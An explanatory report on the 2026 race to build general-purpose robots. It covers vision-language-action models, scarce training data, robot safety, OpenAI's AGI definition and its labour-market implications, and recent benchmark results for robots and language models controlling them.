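# The race to build general-purpose robots, and the aim of outperforming humans at most economic work

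## What are general-purpose robots, and what does a race to build them mean?

A general-purpose robot is meant to learn many different physical jobs, from folding laundry to restocking a shop. Most robots at work today are not general-purpose. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes the world's roughly 5 million industrial robots as single-purpose machines for repetitive tasks such as spray-painting cars. An engineer works out the robot arm's path beforehand, and the arm follows it thousands of times. If a car door arrives ten centimetres to the left, the arm sprays the wrong place unless somebody has fitted a sensor and written a rule for that case.

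A person tells a general-purpose robot its goal in ordinary words, and an AI model uses camera images to work out how the robot's arms and hands should move. Researchers use the term embodied AI for AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, which includes self-driving cars as well as machines with hands. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe it as the overlap between classical robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and AI agents, which can reason and plan but have no bodies. They also concede that the term is partly a marketing device.

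Many of the best-known general-purpose robots are humanoids, which are shaped roughly like a person and designed for places built for people. Not all humanoids have legs. The Hindustan Times describes one called Reflex that stands two metres tall, has jointed arms and pincers for hands, and rolls on a wheeled pedestal. Rachman and colleagues expect much of the physical AI of the next few years to look less human than that.

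### From an instruction to a movement

Such a robot usually runs on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web text and pictures to answer questions about images. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, so that it can use what it has learned about objects such as cups and bins to handle them. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, a model from 2023. Google DeepMind announced one of the newest of these models on 10 November 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026).

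Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to clear the table. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has trained its models on this job, which restaurants call bussing. The robot puts rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model in enough detail to trace how it handles the instruction from start to finish.

The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. It also receives a few earlier frames, taken a second apart, and the current position of every joint. "Clear the table" is too general an instruction to guide an arm, so a second model or a person supplies the next small step. For the same kind of job, the *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the example of putting the paper cup into the rubbish bin.

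Even that leaves out many details, such as how the gripper should hold the cup. π0.7 can therefore use a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. The world model generates images of the scene a few seconds ahead, with the step complete, and the robot's main model uses them as a target. The world model generates new images whenever the step changes, or after four seconds.

A smaller network attached to the main one then generates the movement. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a list of 50 commands, each a target position for the joints or the gripper. Roboticists call this list an action chunk. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so one chunk covers a second of motion, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before a newer chunk replaces the rest. The model therefore gets a new view of the table only two or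 three times a second, and the process repeats until the table is clear.

Kadam and Parsa write the model as a policy π(Aₜ | oₜ). Given an observation oₜ at time t (images, words, joint positions), it assigns probabilities to possible action chunks Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊₄₉]. Using probabilities lets the model represent different ways of doing a task without averaging them. For example, a robot can pick up a cup by the rim or by the handle, but if the model averaged the two movements, the gripper would miss the cup.

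Computing a chunk takes time, and a robot that waited for each one would stop and start. Physical Intelligence avoids this by computing the next chunk while the current one is running. The model treats the commands that will be sent before it finishes as fixed, and fits the new ones to them so that the arm does not jerk. Training prepares it for delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Meituan-Robotics-0*, report similar figures for a desktop robot, which runs at 30 commands and about three predictions a second, with chunks of 50 commands. Acting in chunks also affects safety, because if a child's hand enters the picture just after the model receives an image, the arm may keep moving for up to about half a second based on an outdated view of the table.

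A general-purpose AI model can also control a robot by writing code for it. Kadam and Parsa note that two of Google's general models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, introduced in October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. OpenAI's Astra is a language model that wasn't designed specifically for the physical world, but the Hindustan Times reports that it taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. If this approach proves reliable, a lab that improves its general model may also improve robots.

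### Why training data are scarce

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text exist. Robotics has no comparable stock of data. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours, or less than five months of continuous recording, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. Developers have to make the rest of the data they need, which they do in three main ways.

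Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, produces the data that most closely match what the robot needs. As the operator pours water or folds a shirt, a computer records the camera images and the state of the robot. In training, the model is given one moment of the recording and predicts the next movement, then is adjusted to bring its prediction closer to what the operator did. Because the data come from the robot itself, they contain only movements it can make. But they are expensive to collect, because every hour of recording requires a robot and a person. Operators also often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes their demonstrations clumsy, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

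At a state-funded centre in Wuhan, 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots and produce about 100 usable hours of data a day, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). If all 70 work every day, each hour of data takes more than five hours of labour. At that rate, the centre would need about 100 days to match the roughly 10,000 hours used to train π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 model. A larger training base in Beijing, with more than 150 robots, had delivered nearly 30,000 hours by September 2026, according to Zhang's *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026).

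A model trained by imitation also copies the habits in its recordings. If the dishes in the recordings always go into the tub, the model may put them there even when told to put them elsewhere. Ai and colleagues tested for this by asking for dishes to go in the rubbish and rubbish in the tub. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models.

Training in simulation needs no human operator and, at first, no physical robot. The humanoid maker Figure built a virtual copy of its robot and let it try to walk millions of times, with a program scoring each attempt. The company says this gave the robot years of practice in a few hours, and that the result worked on the real machine. Simulation works much less well for handling objects, partly because an untrained robot almost never succeeds by accident. Understanding AI recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated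 robot to hammer a nail. The robot failed to learn when it was rewarded only for success. When it also earned points for intermediate steps, such as touching the hammer, it learned the task in 50 hours of training, but with an awkward grip. When it started from 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and had better technique.

Simulators also get friction and soft materials wrong, so a skill that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap. To narrow it, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of practice across 94,200 simulated environments. Their robot could then put a real apple on a plate, but they left cloth, rope and food for later work, and a robot clearing a table after dinner would have to handle cloth and food. World models may help, because they learn from video how scenes change and can generate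 practice material. Kadam and Parsa describe DreamGen, a system that helped a humanoid learn 22 new behaviours from teleoperation data for a single task. But world models do badly in situations unlike their training data, so people still have to collect recordings of the real world.

Developers therefore also use a third source, video of people. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) describes a company, Micro1, that pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to film themselves cooking, cleaning and gardening. They send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month, far more than the Wuhan centre collects through teleoperation. But the videos contain no joint commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers. Developers have to infer the missing actions or use the footage only to teach a model how objects behave.

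Nobody knows how much data would be enough. A vice president at Micro1, which sells the data and so has an interest in a high estimate, told Yang "probably billions of hours". Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, thinks what robots learn in sufficiently varied simulations will carry over to the real world. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed are less hopeful.

### Physical safety and semantic safety

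Physical safety means keeping a robot from hurting people through force, speed, falls or faults. For example, a robot might stop when someone walks too close. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) lists this among the abilities of Google DeepMind's July 2026 system.

Semantic safety means preventing a robot from causing harm by misjudging what an instruction or situation means. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A robot could serve the peanuts slowly and gently, without touching anyone, so a force sensor would not detect a problem. Robots also need physical safeguards, because a perfect understanding of allergies would not stop a heavy machine from falling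 on someone.

Sermanet and colleagues observe that, until recently, robot safety research was mostly about avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the machine. That was reasonable when a robot did one job that an engineer had thought through. A robot that accepts any instruction in any kitchen also needs to reason about the consequences of its actions, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) treats this reasoning as a separate layer above collision avoidance. The term "physical safety" is not always limited to the lower layer. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) counts handing hot coffee to a child as a failure of physical safety, though the error is one of judgement.

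Small error rates matter for both. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day.

### Three contests that share the name "race"

Race dynamics are the way competitors' fear of falling behind changes their behavior, including how careful they are. Even a company that isn't reckless may want six more months of testing, and be willing to wait if its rivals do too, but release its robot now because it expects them not to wait. Talk of "the robot race" conflates at least three contests in which this could happen, each with different competitors and goals.

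Companies are competing for a market, and being early could be worth more here than in most industries. Robots that do useful work also record new training data, which makes the next version better and wins more customers. The Shanghai firm AgiBot is counting on this, expecting to gather more data as it sells more robots. But Pathak points out that a robot must already be fairly useful before anyone will put it to work. Until then, a company's lead in sales may bring it little useful data.

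AI labs are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much paid work, such as cooking and bricklaying, is physical, so a lab that takes that definition seriously may need robots. Google DeepMind already links robotics to AGI, and Parada called the July system a milestone towards "solving AGI in the physical world".

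States compete for industrial and strategic strength. Some governments hope robots will revive struggling manufacturing, or let them make critical products without relying on other countries. China's plan for 2026–2030 names embodied intelligence as one of six future sectors to foster, and Hubei, the province around Wuhan, has announced a fund of 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) for humanoid robots.

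One organisation can be in several of these contests at once. Google DeepMind competes with other labs for AGI and with robotics companies for partners and customers, and a government may count its successes as the nation's. Rivalry between states can, however, soften rivalry between companies at home. China's state-backed data centres share what they record, and an analyst at Bernstein Research told Emirates247 that this pushes everyone to work in the same direction. Evidence about one contest is therefore weak evidence about another. A price war among humanoid makers would show that companies are under pressure to sell, but very little about whether an AI lab is about to cut short its safety tests.

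## What do AI labs and robot companies say they are trying to build?

Of the three contests, the one for AGI has the most precisely worded goal. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it would also count that mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI. But the charter commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because the company thinks advocacy alone would not be enough, and it has been trying to build AGI ever since.

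### The charter's definition, word by word

The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter rules out a teleoperated robot, however much work it does. A warehouse robot that needs human help once a day would probably qualify and one that needs it every ten minutes probably would not, but the charter sets no threshold for deciding the cases in between. The word "systems" is broad enough for a lab to count a language model, a robot arm and a self-driving lorry together.

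To "outperform" people, a machine must do a job better than they do, which could mean higher quality, greater speed or lower cost. A robot that folds shirts as neatly as a laundry worker but takes three times as long may still be cheaper if it runs all night. OpenAI doesn't specify which of these measures counts, or whether the comparison is with an average worker or the best one.

"Economically valuable work" suggests paid jobs, but cooking and cleaning at home also have economic value, and several companies want to sell robots to do them. The phrase also doesn't specify a year, although the work people do changes over time. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson points out that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Machines that could do most of the work of 1940 might still be far from able to do most of today's work.

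That leaves "most", and whether AGI needs robots at all depends largely on how one counts it.

### Could a lab reach "most" without robots?

One way to estimate how much paid work software might take over without a body is to count the jobs people could do from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020) made the best-known estimate during the COVID-19 pandemic, in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* They used surveys in which US workers describe their jobs, covering nearly 1,000 occupations, and ruled out an occupation if it met any of 15 conditions, such as most workers being outdoors every day or handling objects being very important. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of jobs and 46% of wages. A system that outperformed people in all of these jobs but no others would therefore not outperform them at most work, measured by either jobs or wages.

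Measured by wages, though, the system would fall only slightly short. Occupations with 8.6% of jobs and 6.3% of wages were classed as impossible to do from home only because employees deal directly with the public. If software could serve the public by phone or screen in all of them, the totals would rise to about 46% of jobs and 52% of wages, and the system would count as AGI by wages but not by jobs. Some of those jobs surely need someone in the room, so 52% is a high estimate.

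The classification is also rough. It counted childcare workers as able to work from home and travel agents as unable to, and Dingel and Neiman reversed both when they rated the occupations by their own judgement. They regard the US figure of 37% as an upper bound. Classifying teachers as unable to work from home would lower it by about six points. Poorer countries have lower shares, and they matter here because OpenAI's definition refers to humans in general. In Mexico and Turkey, fewer than 25% of jobs can be done from home.

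Most jobs mix the two kinds of work. A nurse writes notes and also lifts patients, so counting whole jobs misses the notes. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* reports a count of tasks instead. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labelled every task in the same database and marked 34% as possible to do remotely. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled as remote, which suggests that software could take over far fewer whole jobs than the 37% implies.

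Counting hours suggests the opposite. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that about two-thirds of US working hours go on nonphysical work, including the nurse's note-writing. A system confined to computers could therefore do "most" work if it could handle nearly all of those hours. Yee and colleagues did not think existing software could, because about a third of them draw on social and emotional skills. They estimated that software agents could handle 44% of all working hours and robots another 13%, so the total of 57% passed half only with robots included. The estimate dates from November 2025, and software has improved since. It also covers what technology could do in principle, including technology that existed only in laboratories, which is a lower standard than outperforming people.

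Automation would itself change which work is valuable. Epoch AI's essay models the output of the economy, Y, as

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of all other work, α is the weight of remote work and A stands for technology. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can stand in for the other.

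In the essay's pessimistic case, σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1, and α is 0.34. If software supplies unlimited remote work while the amount of physical work stays the same, the first term in the brackets vanishes. Output then rises to 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its old level, and can't go higher because physical work limits it. If half the displaced office workers take up physical jobs, output reaches about 1.9 times its old level. Nearly all income from work would by then go to physical work, because it would be scarce. Remote work's share would shrink, much as farming's fell to 1–2% of US output after machines made food cheap. Even if a lab's software had once covered most work, measured by wages, most of the valuable work would now be physical.

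With σ well above 1, remote work becomes more important as it gets cheaper, output grows more than tenfold, and robots are not needed right away. The essay argues that this is more likely, partly because US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020 while roughly a third of workers moved to working from home. It acknowledges that this evidence is disputed, since official figures may have missed a drop in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

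### OpenAI leaves robotics and returns

OpenAI once put its robotics work on hold. In October 2019 it showed a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube after the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice, although the best version succeeded only 20% to 60% of the time. It closed the robotics team in October 2020, which became public in 2021 when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast.

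Zaremba's explanation, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, was that robots supplied too little data. Zaremba thought pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large amount of existing material such as text, was a hundred times cheaper as a way to make models more intelligent. A robotics company would have carried on, Zaremba thought, but OpenAI wanted AGI. OpenAI had defined that goal by economic work, much of which is physical, but concluded that training on text was the quickest way to reach it.

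Accounts differ on when OpenAI restarted its robotics team. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) dates the new team to 2024, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Figure to develop models for humanoids. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* gives January 2025. The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure said it would develop its own AI. By then OpenAI no longer treated robotics as a distraction from its main work. It described the team in a job advertisement, *Control Systems Software Engineer, Robotics*, as pushing towards "AGI-level intelligence in dynamic, real-world settings".

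Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a robotics hiring drive at the end of May 2026. In the near term, OpenAI planned for robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure, according to Ticong (2026) in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*. In the longer term, it imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need". By October, Altman was saying that OpenAI would build its own humanoid and first demonstrate it in 2027, according to Parvez (2026) in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*. He also said that the robot's "brain" was harder to make than its body.

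In November OpenAI broke up the team again, moving the researchers into its main research group and the hardware and applied staff into its product organisation. The change was so sudden that OpenAI had already booked a stand at a robotics conference in Austin, and Shao found the stand empty. The company told Shao that it was speeding robotics up. At the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on Sora, a model that generates video and so has to learn something about how objects behave. Since then GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, had proved able to control robots directly. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) cites an Nvidia study in which an agent built on Astra succeeded at 74.8% of object-handling tasks in a simulated benchmark, against 51% for the best specialised robotics model.

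OpenAI may also have had a financial motive. It reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and Altman had told staff in 2025 to give up "side quests". The technical explanation is still plausible. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably no longer sees robotics as a special problem. But Shi pointed out that large language models are slow and run on distant servers, so a robot relying on one would need a constant connection. Shi expects small specialised models on the robot itself to remain useful.

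In both 2020 and 2026, OpenAI judged that general models were improving faster than specialised robotics. It stopped working on robots in 2020 to focus on the general model, then decided in 2026 that this model should run them.

### Smarter than humans, or worth $100 billion

OpenAI's descriptions of AGI have meanwhile shifted from work to intelligence. In a 2023 essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI described it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and imagined everyone having help with "almost any cognitive task". *About*, OpenAI's current description of itself, uses the same definition. OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter, so it now has two published definitions, and a system could meet only one of them. A program could be generally smarter than humans without doing any physical work, and a collection of competent robots and office programs might do most paid work without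 being generally smarter than anyone.

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) repeats the mission but uses neither definition of AGI and gives no test for deciding when it has arrived. He promises to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible and looks forward to "universal prosperity".

For several years OpenAI's business depended on how AGI was defined, because under its agreement with Microsoft, the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its versions. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion.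 OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by whether systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A popular enough chatbot could meet the profit test without being able to do physical work, and robots that did half the world's work would fail it if they were sold at cost.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, which would mean the two companies no longer have to agree on what AGI is.

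### What robot makers promise

Robot makers talk more about labour than about intelligence. Tesla wants its Optimus humanoid to take over unsafe, repetitive or boring tasks, and in its September 2025 master plan it made "sustainable abundance" the company's overall goal. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, argues in the company's master plan that the United States has millions of unsafe or undesirable jobs and that an ageing population will make workers harder to find. 1X, which makes a humanoid for the home, aims to supply abundant labour through safe robots.

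Physical Intelligence and Skild focus on the AI and leave most of the hardware to others. Physical Intelligence says it aims to bring general-purpose AI into the physical world. Skild wants to build a single "brain" that can run any robot on any task, and it too has pointed to industries short of staff.

Google DeepMind aims to solve AGI in the physical world, but some of its researchers have proposed a definition of AGI that does not require physical ability. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the company proposed measuring progress towards AGI by cognitive tasks, and treated physical ability as something that makes a system more general.

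The promises to relieve labour shortages and to make labour abundant can conflict. A robot takes nobody's job when it covers a night shift that a care home cannot fill, but abundant labour means robots cheap and numerous enough to compete for jobs that people have and want to keep. Adcock says openly in his plan that he expects the cost of labour to fall to the price of renting a robot. Customers would welcome that, but the rental price would cap the wages of people who do the same work.

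### Replacing workers or complementing them

Brynjolfsson objects to the goal itself. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what a worker used to do, from augmentation, in which it lets a worker do something new. Both raise output per hour, but they leave workers with different bargaining power. A building firm that needs a crane driver has to share some of what the crane earns, but it can keep everything if the crane works alone. A fully automated society could still share its wealth widely, but most people's incomes would then depend on the decisions of the machines' owners, and they would have little power to object if the owners changed their minds. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human.

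He also thinks that copying human work is a poor way to create value. If Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built machines that did every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to burning incense for the sick, the Greeks would have had all the leisure they wanted but nowhere near modern health or living standards. Most of the value created since then came from goods and services that nobody had at the time. Daedalus's machines would still have met OpenAI's definition of AGI for the economy of their day.

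The charter's wording also favours replacing workers over augmenting them. An exoskeleton that let one bricklayer do the work of three might be very valuable, but it wouldn't bring AGI any closer, because it isn't autonomous and doesn't itself outperform humans. Brynjolfsson argues that engineers and managers lean towards replacement too. Engineers like to target human tasks because they already know that the tasks are possible. Managers can swap a machine for a worker without redesigning the business, and a humanoid makes that swap even easier. He doesn't oppose all automation, and notes that dangerous, dull and dirty tasks are often the first to be automated, but he thinks the market rewards replacement too much and augmentation too little.

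The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) give the best reply in *The Turing Transformation*. They argue that a researcher's intention to copy a human task is a poor guide to who will gain from the result. A robot that carries plasterboard around a building site automates the labourer's task, but the plasterer no longer has to wait for boards and gets more done. In their words, "one person's automation can be another's augmentation", and the effect on the distribution of income depends on whose tasks the machine takes. OpenAI's plans fit this argument well. Its infrastructure robots are supposed to help skilled builders, and a personal robot would give a parent back an evening, though a cleaner might lose a client.

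This counts against the idea that engineers can sort inventions into good and bad beforehand. It is less reassuring about machines that do nearly everything, because it depends on people having other tasks to move to. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% could expand to fill the day and make the worker far more productive. The essay points out that there might instead be less legal work for lawyers in that position, and fewer of them might be needed.

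The effect on jobs depends largely on whether demand grows. Brynjolfsson's example is the jet engine, which let each pilot carry far more passengers but increased the number of pilots, because so many more people flew and planes still needed pilots. The closer a system comes to outperforming people at most work, the fewer jobs still need them, and the more their incomes depend on redistribution. Altman accepts something like this in *Our principles*, where he writes that governments may need "new economic models" to let everyone share in the gains, and promises that OpenAI will resist the concentration of power. Brynjolfsson's worry would still apply, since people whose work nobody needs would have little leverage to make OpenAI or anyone else keep such a promise.

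## How much physical work can robots do today?

Robots are far from meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI, because outperforming people at most physical work would mean being good at thousands of jobs. The best robots of late 2026 do a few narrow jobs almost reliably enough for a factory, and attempt many others with results that range from perfect to hopeless. But on some tests, they have improved more since September than in the whole year before.

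### Narrow jobs in working factories

The strongest recent result from a real workplace comes from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada announced in November. A humanoid running it picked and packed car parts with 96% success. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, worked on live production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed.

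Google DeepMind presents this as a pilot. A robot that fails one time in 25 still needs someone to check its trays. Kanishka Rao, a director at the company, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada also said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of tasks. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training had brought large improvements. The robot therefore probably reached 96% largely through practice, and that figure may be a poor guide to how it would do in another part of the plant.

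A robot with only one job can do better still. Kommersant's *IFR*, a Russian news report on the humanoid market, describes a robot at the battery maker CATL that fits connectors with more than 99% accuracy and has entirely replaced manual labour at that step. Figure reported that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator stepping in.

Success rates drop as tasks become more varied. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists Google DeepMind's own results for its July model, which succeeded 76.3% of the time when picking things up from a shelf but 45.7% when picking them up from the floor. With a different pair of hands, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, perhaps because a bulb has to line up with its socket before it will turn. It succeeded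 44% of the time at tying a rubbish bag and 32% at using a dustpan. In laboratory tests of more than 200 tasks, version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task, but even a doubling would bring the dustpan rate to only 64%.

Generalist, another robotics company, has made more progress towards robots that can do many different tasks. Its GEN-1.5 model succeeds at about 60% of simple tasks after a single short demonstration. That rate is too low for factory work, but one demonstration is much quicker than weeks of retraining.

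### General models at the controls

OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra could control robots directly by the time the company moved its robotics researchers into its main research group in November 2026. Two tests from late November show how well such models control robots.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model.

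Performance varied hugely between tasks. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the trouble was mostly in grasping. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, despite having information that it was fragile.

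The language models also had help with walking. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the perfect walking scores are partly due to it. Anthropic found in its own experiments that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, and do much better when they supervise an already trained controller.

The second test, Robots' Last Exam, used whole jobs. It set 16 workflows, taken from the US occupational database that Dingel and Neiman had used to count remote jobs, in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. One kind of job requires the robot to fetch the right utensils, work a machine and finish a drink. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none of the nine models tested completed any of the 16 with a simulated two-armed robot. The robot's body was clearly part of the problem, because some models did better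 when they controlled a pair of free-floating grippers instead. Even then, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed only five of the 16 workflows, and Astra completed one.

The models did far better on short, separate tasks where the scene was already set up. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80, or 57.5%. If a job had five steps, each with an independent 57.5% chance of success, the robot would finish the whole job only about 6% of the time. To finish 90% of such jobs, it would need a success rate of about 98% on each step. This is only a rough guide, because real steps aren't independent and a robot that notices a mistake can sometimes try again, but it helps explain how a model can complete more than half of the short tasks and still fail at almost all full jobs.

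Both tests took place in simulation. On physical robots, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark called RoboDojo-RC. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. A single attempt lasts about three minutes and costs around $12, but nine attempts fail for every one that succeeds.

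Slowness is a problem even when the robot succeeds. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* found that the first version of Astra, released in September, had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. Some of the delay comes from the software connecting the model to the robot, which engineers can fix without a better model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. New controls let Astra change the arms' speed and send several commands without generating a new answer for each one. It then succeeded all ten times, in a median of four minutes, and the average computing cost fell from about $164 to $13.

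Rankings in these tests depend on which tasks the designers include. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined Astra's brief lead on RoboDojo's 42-task simulated benchmark. Some tasks need precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Others need "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. Astra did very well at the second kind and struggled with the first, while the best specialised robot models did the opposite. A few more precision tasks might have put another model first. The result supports OpenAI's view that general models are useful for robots, but it doesn't establish that they can replace specialised ones.

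### How many robots there are, and what they do

Published counts of humanoids differ widely, mostly because they cover different things. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, put worldwide sales in 2025 at about 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. That figure covers industrial and professional service use but not consumer or military humanoids, and the federation counts medical robots separately. To be included, a robot must look human-like and operate autonomously in a place designed for people, though it doesn't need legs.

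The research firm Interact Analysis instead counted production, and found that manufacturers made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 the year before, according to Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*. Production includes robots that went to consumers, robots that makers kept to collect data and robots still unsold at the end of the year, so both figures can be right.

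Both figures include many robots that aren't doing real-world work. Interact Analysis found only about 10% of the 20,000, or roughly 2,000 machines, in real-world applications, and Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) adds that most of those were in small trials. Large, long-term installations with a clear business case hardly existed. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said that many of its 7,000 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data, and that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots in a plant.

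Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026. That would be about four and a half times Interact Analysis's 20,000, which is a fairer comparison than the federation's 7,000 because the forecast covers humanoid shipments in general. Most of the new robots aren't doing ordinary jobs. The Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites an estimate by Counterpoint, another research firm, that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. If that share held all year, fewer than 36,000 of the 90,000 would be for other uses. By comparison, companies installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024.

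Humanoid counts also miss general-purpose robots of other shapes, such as a pair of arms on a bench. In its survey of robot abilities, Epoch AI assesses whichever autonomous robot does a task best, regardless of shape. It excludes most industrial robots because they follow scripts or a remote operator. No published count covers exactly the robots that matter most here, which are those of any shape that can learn many jobs and already do at least one for pay.

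### Why sporting feats predict little

Humanoids competed in the high jump and table tennis at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in the summer of 2026. Competing in these events doesn't show that a robot can load a washing machine, even though most people find laundry much easier than the high jump.

Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, explains why the assumption fails with what he calls the "blind gymnast" problem. Practice in simulation works when the simulation closely matches reality, as it does for a body moving over a flat, familiar floor. The resulting robot is like a gymnast performing a well-practised routine in a blindfold. It looks superb until it meets a kerb, a wall or a small child, then falls over because it can't adapt.

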